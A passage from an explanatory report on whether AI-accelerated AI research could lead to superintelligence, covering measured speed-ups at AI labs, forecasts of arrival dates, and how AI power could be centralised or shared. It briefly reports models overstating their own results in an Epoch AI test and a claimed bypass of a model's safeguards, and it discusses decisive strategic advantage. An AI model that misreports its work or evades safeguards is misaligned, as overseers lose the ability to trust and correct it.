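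MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on how much thinking AI could do. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. If AI contributed 1 per cent as much research as people do and its contribution grew tenfold each year, it would equal the human contribution after two years and be a hundred times as large after four. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

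This argument does not require λ/β to be above 1, because growth can come from buying more chips as well as from AI improving itself. But it will persuade only people who believe that technology is held back by a shortage of thinking. That is nearly true in mathematics, but in drug development, where trials take years, a hundred times as much thinking might bring new drugs only a little sooner.

### Other routes from AGI to superintelligence

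Self-improvement is one of four routes that Genewein and colleagues consider. They expect progress on several at once, and they expect gains on one to help the others.

The most predictable route to more capable AI is to keep scaling up computing power, models and data. One estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year implies a ten-billion-fold increase over a decade. For every copy of a model that a developer runs today, it could then run more copies than there are people on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse also find that effective compute for pre-training grows more than tenfold a year. When they include post-training, they put the growth above thirtyfold, using an informal estimate from Anthropic.

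The tenfold trend is unlikely to last a full decade, because spending on hardware would have to rise 2.5-fold every year, reaching about 9,500 times its current level. If spending stopped growing but chips and algorithms kept improving at the rates Genewein and colleagues use, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, or about 3.4 million-fold in ten years. This growth does not depend on AI taking over research, since people achieved most of the past gains in algorithms.

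Another route is a new kind of AI, such as a different network architecture or brain-like hardware. Developers would probably look for one if current methods stopped improving, but nobody can forecast when they would find one.

Superintelligence could also emerge from many AGIs working together, as a research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. AI organisations might need fewer layers of management than human ones, since an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. However, human groups benefit from their members' different skills and ideas, and it is unclear how much a million copies of the same model would gain by consulting each other.

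Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks that could slow these routes, along with ways to overcome them:

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good training material | Simulations, practice by trial and error, data made by AI |
| Money and resources | Chips, energy and investment cannot keep growing | Income from AI, more efficient systems |
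| Current methods | Large neural networks cannot reach AGI | Additions to present methods, or new ones |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Many cheap AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI cannot form new concepts from raw experience | Learning through interaction, groups of AIs |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure superhuman ability quickly | Tests built by AI, open-ended scientific goals |
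| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

The data bottleneck differs between fields. Chan and colleagues say the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, a model can instead make its own attempts and learn from those a computer confirms. In biology, a laboratory has to test a proposed mechanism before a model can learn from the result.

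The abstraction barrier is more speculative. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report, hypothesises that AI learns concepts people have already extracted from the world and may be unable to discover fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think such a model would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. Nobody has run this experiment at full scale, so it illustrates the hypothesis but gives it little support. Genewein and colleagues also think that even if the barrier exists, many AGIs working at great speed could together far surpass human organisations.

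Of the seven bottlenecks, only deliberate slowdown is a choice. Ord mentions limits on how much AI capabilities may rise in a month and compulsory pauses at certain levels of ability. Either measure could keep the generation time from shrinking too far, even if AI could do the research much faster.

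## Measured progress and forecasts of when superintelligence could arrive

For a long time, the main evidence on whether AI was speeding up AI research came from theory and from company staff's accounts of their own work. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released internal figures, and outside evaluators spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Most of the results suggest a speed-up, though there is serious evidence against a large one. All the results concern systems that people can still check, so they are better evidence of how soon AI could automate research than of how soon superintelligence would follow.

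### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusual access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

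METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

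The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Only the first explanation would make Anthropic's recent speed-up look larger than it was.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. The estimate still deserves more weight than a company's account of itself, because METR saw the evidence and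 had no product to sell.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

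### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and stresses that the figure is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains that progress in effective compute comes from both hardware and algorithms, and researchers mainly improve the algorithms. If hardware and algorithms used to contribute equally and hardware keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

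Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and chips matter equally and the supply of chips is fixed, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace would therefore take four times as much labour, and tripling it would take nine times as much. Cotra guesses that a speed-up of this size would now take about ten times as much labour, because new ideas have become harder to find. With that increase, a researcher at Anthropic would do ten days' work in a day.

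Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. This is weaker support than it looks, because people judge their own productivity badly. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and its framing, and noted that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

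Those tools were much weaker than today's, and trials have since become harder to run. When METR (2026) attempted a new one, some developers held back the tasks where AI would help most, because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Leaving out such tasks will make a trial underestimate the benefit of AI.

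Counts of code can also mislead, because a line of code may not be worth as much as it used to be. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the value of a line of code has not fallen. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

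A more serious challenge to the 80 per cent figure comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone would speed up progress by 46 per cent, and doubling chips alone by 37 per cent. Once Tadepalli accounts for the extra chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This result is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, since experiments and training have separate budgets. The distinction between labour and chips matters for future progress because a company can copy AI researchers far more easily than it can add chips.

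### OpenAI's training loss

Benchmarks stop being useful once models master them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, therefore proposes that developers compare how well their models predict text. He published OpenAI's own record to start the practice.

A model that has only been through pre-training gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is another way to express the loss. The model with a loss of 0.69 would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

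In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models, all tested on OpenAI code that the models had not seen in training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown at this stage.

The timing fits the idea that AI has begun to improve its own training, but OpenAI may instead have been catching up after a delay. gw, an anonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could have fixed its old problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used spare chips to scale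 up several times in quick succession. If so, the steep fall should level off. There is less than a year of data, which is too little to rule this out.

Loss also doesn't measure a large part of what makes models capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pre-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises the same problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki and called loss an excellent research tool that has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on development.

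The reverse has also happened. OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but two broad indices of ability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model can become much better at prediction without improving as much at long tasks.

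Progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of ability around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. It found no acceleration in the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. A new method can therefore speed up progress by itself for a while, mainly on the kinds of task it suits.

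### What AI does in the laboratory

OpenAI has published the most detail about daily work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher reached a record high, though researchers also had more chips. One team stopped holding help sessions because few people came.

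People still made the big decisions. Only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's next set of figures, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers October. Agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed 75 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August.

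These percentages describe the tasks that researchers chose to give agents, which are not a representative sample of all research. Researchers presumably keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to do badly. As agents improve, people will also give them harder tasks, so the success rate could stay flat even as the agents become much more useful.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research taste, the judgement about which experiments to run, separately from coding. This judgement has long seemed the hardest part of research to automate. On eight open-ended research tasks, a model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt among 24 recruited experts on each task. The models' efficiency has doubled about every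 three months since December 2025. These results are direct evidence against the idea that people will keep an advantage in research taste, at least on problems that someone has already set and can score.

Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history* describes a similar test that Anthropic ran on real work. The company took 129 decision points from its coding sessions, showed each model the work so far and asked what to do next. Claude Mythos Preview chose better than the human 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the older Opus 4.5. But Anthropic picked moments just before a person took a detour, which favours the models because they are being compared with people's mistakes. The improvement between the two models is therefore more informative than the 64 per cent figure.

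Taste is also hard to score. For another benchmark, Anthropic asked safety researchers to choose between pairs of research proposals, and estimates that researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77 per cent of the time.

### Evidence against a large speed-up

Google DeepMind looked for a similar effect in its own work and did not find one. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes the company's October report. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind put down to more compute and organisational investment.

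Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later seemed to contradict this. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been using the term loosely for any help from AI, or the situation may have changed over the autumn. An index compiled over many months is better evidence than a remark in an interview, though it could be slow to reflect a recent change. If the October finding is right, companies with comparable models are getting very different amounts of help from them.

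Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the method.

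*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

These failures are compatible with a doubling of the pace at Anthropic. Most AI research consists of small improvements, and an agent that fixes bugs and runs experiments can speed those up without having an original idea. However, Epoch's test used a single method and Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, so together they provide little evidence about originality in general. The models have also improved since.

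### From faster research to superintelligence

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the Anthropic assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

Davidson's reasoning follows the feedback loop from the previous section. Better models supply more research labour, and this effect has been much stronger than he expected. For the loop to work, more labour must also raise total research effort, even if the number of chips stays the same. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace without running out of chips for experiments, so Davidson rejects the most pessimistic views of the chip bottleneck, but he thinks it could still take effect later. Some algorithms may also work only in larger models, which would again tie progress to hardware. Finally, more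 research effort must produce better models. Reinforcement learning made this easier than expected for a time, but it may not stay easy.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, by Lorica (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Even if the finding is right, superintelligence would arrive within that year only if progress became very fast.

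Cotra finds that if the acceleration compounds, with each improvement in the models making researchers faster still, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it extends a trend from about twelve months of data, on tasks with clear answers, to a level of ability that no benchmark covers.

Customer spending is evidence that does not depend on benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the growth rate of their combined revenue rises as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company grows any faster. Revenue matters to the feedback loop mainly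 because it pays for chips.

### What the forecasts predict

Dates for "superintelligence" often refer to quite different events:

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, November 2026 | Nearly full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence, if the acceleration compounds | Within a year, by naive extrapolation |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a goal) |
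| Altman, February 2026 | Early versions of superintelligence | Possibly by the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic's staff, August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | By 2030, according to 91 per cent |
| US adults, August 2026 | The same | By 2030, according to 39 per cent |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks | Around 2034, since brought forward |
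| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 (median) |

In a speech at an AI summit in New Delhi, Altman said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. The second claim is about total capacity, so a very large number of copies of an AI no better than a good professional could make it true. Most researchers would not call any one of those copies a superintelligence.

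*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a forecast by Todd that extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share can't exceed 100 per cent, so its growth must eventually slow, and the last few per cent may be the hardest work to automate.

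The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines superintelligence as an AI system whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This specifies the margin, which most definitions leave vague, but measuring it would require a scale for comparing such gaps.

The last two forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The institute asked the panel for a date assuming the event happens this century, so the answers exclude the chance that it comes later or never. The panel answered in April and May, before the summer's attacks by AI agents, the METR assessment and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

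### Different events or different beliefs

Some of these forecasts are easy to reconcile. A Nobel-level discovery requires one outstanding success, whereas the institute's event requires AI to beat very good professionals in every occupation of a certain kind. A single occupation, perhaps one in which clients insist on long personal relationships, could delay the institute's event for decades. Someone could therefore expect the discovery by 2030 and the institute's event in 2050 without contradiction.

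Altman's date for superintelligence is about twenty years earlier than the panel's date for its event. The difference between the events can't explain this gap. By almost any researcher's definition, a superintelligence would also outperform 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, so it can't arrive before the panel's event. Part of the gap may come from the word "early", and Altman described a possibility, whereas the panel gave medians. The rest must be a real disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

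Anthropic's surveys, reported in *The AI expectations gap* (2026), isolate that disagreement better, because staff and the public answered questions about the same event in the same month. They largely agreed about what AI could already do, but differed by 52 percentage points about what it would be able to do by 2030. Staff see unreleased models and know more about what is coming. But they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, and many will benefit if it happens, so their confidence isn't independent evidence.

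Wording can still have a large effect on forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50 per cent chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that people think differently about whole jobs, and that surveys with different wording are hard to compare even when they ask about nearly the same event.

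The arrival date depends heavily on whether the speed-up compounds. Suppose the expert panel is right that the event would come in 2050 at the old pace, after another 24 years of progress. If the pace doubled once and stayed there, the event would come in about 12 years, around 2038. If the pace instead doubled every year, starting at twice the old rate, the first three years would bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth of progress. The remaining ten years' worth would take about seven months, so the event would come in mid-2030. Two people could agree on how far AI has to go and how fast it is improving today, and still differ by eight years on when the event will come.

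### How earlier forecasts fared

Early predictions about machines that could do everything were much too optimistic. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Forecasts for particular tests have more often been too cautious. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems, by the middle of 2022. They predicted a top score of 12.7 per cent, and the best model scored 50.3 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

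People who expected trends to stay constant have also been wrong. METR measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. It first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Growth seemed faster from 2024, but only six data points supported this. According to *METR Time Horizons*, data from later models confirmed a doubling every three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year. Specialists also underestimated progress in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

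The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been wrong in both directions within two years. *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario, described AI automating AI research and reaching superintelligence around the end of 2027. By December 2025 progress looked slower, and the group's new model moved the automation of coding to the early 2030s. Mowshowitz now puts the speed-up measured by METR several months ahead of the original scenario. A date that can move by six or seven years in eight months is a poor basis for a policy that only works if the date is right, even though forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes.

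## What can be centralised or distributed

People often describe a plan for superintelligence as centralised or distributed, but most plans are a mixture of the two. A plan has to answer at least five questions:

- Who develops the systems?
- Who holds the weights?
- Who may use the systems?
- Who receives the profits?
- Who makes the rules?

Whether one aspect of superintelligence is centralised rarely determines whether the others are. A government could take custody of a model's weights but let the company that trained it sell access and keep the profits. A company that develops a model alone could still let anyone use it, and could pay most of its earnings into a public fund.

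Nobody can give everyone a model's weights and still decide who may use the model, because developers lose control once they publish the weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Keeping the weights from the public doesn't guarantee control either. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, a language model, only to researchers and others it had approved, and about a week later someone leaked them.

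### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

AI companies often promise to "democratise" AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that they use the word for four different goals:

- **Use:** making AI easier for many people to use, for example by lowering its price.
- **Development:** helping more people to build and adapt AI. More than 1,000 volunteers spent a year developing BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.
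- **Profits:** sharing the money that AI earns.
- **Governance:** giving more people influence over decisions about use, development and profits.

These goals can conflict. An AI tool that discovers drugs can also discover toxins, and few people other than pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using it. Seger and colleagues suggest that a few designated users could operate such a tool while everyone who needs the resulting drugs can get them. If voters chose this arrangement, they would make governance of the tool more democratic while limiting who can use it.

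Profits can also be shared without sharing anything else. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) suggests that a follower of the philosopher John Rawls might leave control of AI to trusted parties and spread the benefits through taxes and a universal basic income. Seger and colleagues describe a voluntary alternative, the Windfall Clause, under which a company would agree to donate part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a set share of the world's economic output, such as 1 per cent. One per cent of world output is more than $1 trillion, far above any company's annual profit to date, so a company would owe nothing until AI made it much more profitable.

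Seger and colleagues give governance priority over the other three goals, which are wide use, development and profit-sharing. Each of these can do harm, so they think these goals are worth pursuing only if the people affected want them. A citizens' assembly is one way to find out what people want. Organisers choose members at random so that they resemble the whole population, experts brief them, and they deliberate before making recommendations. Random selection avoids a weakness of open consultations, which mostly attract people who already care about the subject.

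This argument is about legitimacy, and a fair process could still produce a dangerous policy. The argument also leaves open who counts as affected. An assembly of Americans could represent the United States perfectly and still exclude most of the people whose lives a superintelligence would change. Seger and colleagues mention global assemblies as a possible answer, but companies and governments would have to agree to follow the assemblies' recommendations.

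Seger and colleagues advise people who only mean making AI available to everyone to say "broad accessibility" instead of "democratization", but few researchers have done so. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that in papers on language processing and machine learning, "democratization" mostly means access. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which AI is democratic only if democratic systems control or substantially influence its development, alignment and governance.

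### Access without control

In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) argues that companies that "democratise" large AI systems only lease access to them and keep control. He compares these systems to nuclear power, which only powerful organisations can operate. In his view, free software libraries and mid-sized models that people can run themselves don't solve the problem, because users still lack other things needed to create a large system, such as data, labour and capital.

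Rehak is right that a subscription gives a user no say in how a company runs its model. But people can control things they can't build. Few voters could build a nuclear power station, yet the governments they elect can license one or close it. Rehak's comparison is therefore a better argument against distributing development than against democratic governance.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, sharpens the distinction with terms from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A person who can use a technology as they like has a freedom, while a person who can decide how others use it has a power. Publishing a model gives everyone the freedom but nobody the power, and it makes collective rules harder to enforce. Shevlane concludes that the only way to distribute the developer's power is to make the developer answer to a wider system of governance.

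He also doubts that access makes people more equal. If handcuffs became widely available, police officers would still be the only people legally allowed to make arrests. Similarly, an employee can't use an AI surveillance system on their boss, even if both can buy it.

Shevlane's contrast leaves out one advantage of holding the weights, which is that nobody can take the model away. Hohfeld called this kind of protection an "immunity". Someone who depends on a model for their work might value that immunity more than a small share in deciding the rules.

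### Two hypothetical arrangements

The world's governments could build a single superintelligence together and let everyone use it, or thirty companies could each build their own but all have to obey the same government.

| | One public project | Thirty companies under one government |
|---|---|---|
| Development | One laboratory | Thirty companies |
| Weights | One laboratory | Thirty companies |
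| Use | Everyone, on equal terms | Paying customers whom the government permits |
| Profits | Equal payments to everyone | The companies' owners |
| Rules | The project's governing body | One government |

The public project centralises development but distributes use and profits. A user who disliked its model would have no alternative, and a flaw in the model would affect everyone at once. The thirty companies distribute development, so a customer could switch to a competitor if one raised its prices. But a customer barred by the government couldn't switch, because all thirty companies would have to refuse them.

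Government control can itself be shared widely or narrowly. If voters can remove the government, they have some control over all thirty companies, though people in other countries have none. The project's governing body could be either an elected assembly or three officials.

### Monopoly, decisive strategic advantage and singleton

An ordinary monopoly is a company that is the only seller of something. It can charge high prices and neglect its customers, but it still has to obey the law, and a government can tax it, regulate it or break it up.

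A decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom discussed in his 2014 book, is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else, including governments. Altman's scenario of a company that can "melt everyone else's GPUs" comes close to it. Such an advantage differs from a monopoly, because a company that sold every AI subscription in the world might still have to comply with a court order. A laboratory with a secret superintelligence might hold the advantage without having any customers.

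A singleton, another of Bostrom's terms, is a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or a superintelligence that no person controls. The term does not imply that this body uses its power well or badly.

Whoever holds a decisive strategic advantage could use it to create a singleton, but might choose not to. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to set up a world government by force, though it is unclear whether its lead would have been enough to dominate the world. Countries could also form a singleton by agreement, even if none of them had a decisive strategic advantage. The council in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would probably not be a singleton, because its members would keep the final say on most matters other than AI.

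### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large companies more weight. With *n* equal companies, the index is 10,000 ÷ *n*.

| Developers' shares | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with 10% each | 10 × 10² | 1,000 |
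| Four with 25% each | 4 × 25² | 2,500 |
| One with 70%, three with 10% each | 70² + 3 × 10² | 5,200 |
| One with 100% | 100² | 10,000 |

The 2023 US Merger Guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market split equally among four developers would score 2,500.

The index can be high even when more than a billion people use AI, because it depends on the developers' shares, not the number of users. If four developers had 250 million users each, the index would be 2,500. If each doubled its users, two billion people would have access and the index would still be 2,500.

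The result also depends on what is being measured. If thirty equal companies operated under one government and bought all their chips from one supplier, the index would be only 333 for development but 10,000 for both chip supply and rule-making.

For superintelligence, the index's most serious weakness is that it measures market share, not ability. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would have no market share from it, however powerful it was. Four developers with equal sales could therefore have an index of 2,500 even when one of them had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

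### Developers, chips and profits in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest models that the public can use. If they divided the market equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would be 3,333. Unequal shares would raise it, and counting Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the Chinese developers would lower it. The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the strongest public models.

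Computing power is more concentrated than development. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC needs to produce them. Some developers also depend on competitors, as Anthropic does when it rents computing power from Google. The US government can use export controls to limit which countries buy the best chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no one party can cut off the rest.

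Any profits go mainly to the companies' owners. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Such a sale would let many more people own part of the company, but only in proportion to what they could afford to invest.

### The US government's power over releases

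In June 2026 the US government set up a system for seeing new models early, and used a different power to withdraw two models that were already on sale.

The early-access system comes from *Executive Order 14409*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, some of whom the developer and the government choose together. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

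The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review period were too short. Storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems could also attract attackers. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rule-making and accountability.

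Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls that covered everyone outside the United States and all foreign nationals inside it. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that the administration had first asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to pause the release.

The directive also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it could only be sure of complying by disabling both models for every customer, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that the concern was about Fable, and that the method amounted to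 asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little basis for judging the dispute.

Access to Fable 5 returned about two and a half weeks after the order, when the government relaxed the controls, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic held the weights throughout. The government did not possess the models but decided who could use them, and the users had no say. Anthropic's immediate compliance is also good evidence that it did not have a decisive strategic advantage, even though it had some of the most capable models in the world.

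*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That seems fair, since a company that has seen the government withdraw a competitor's model has good reason to seek approval before releasing its own, even if the law doesn't require it. But licensing systems usually have published criteria, and in mid-October the government had not yet released its framework. Outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covered or whether developers could share them with other governments. Such sharing matters for safety, because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create a transparent process for doing so.

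### The White House Accord

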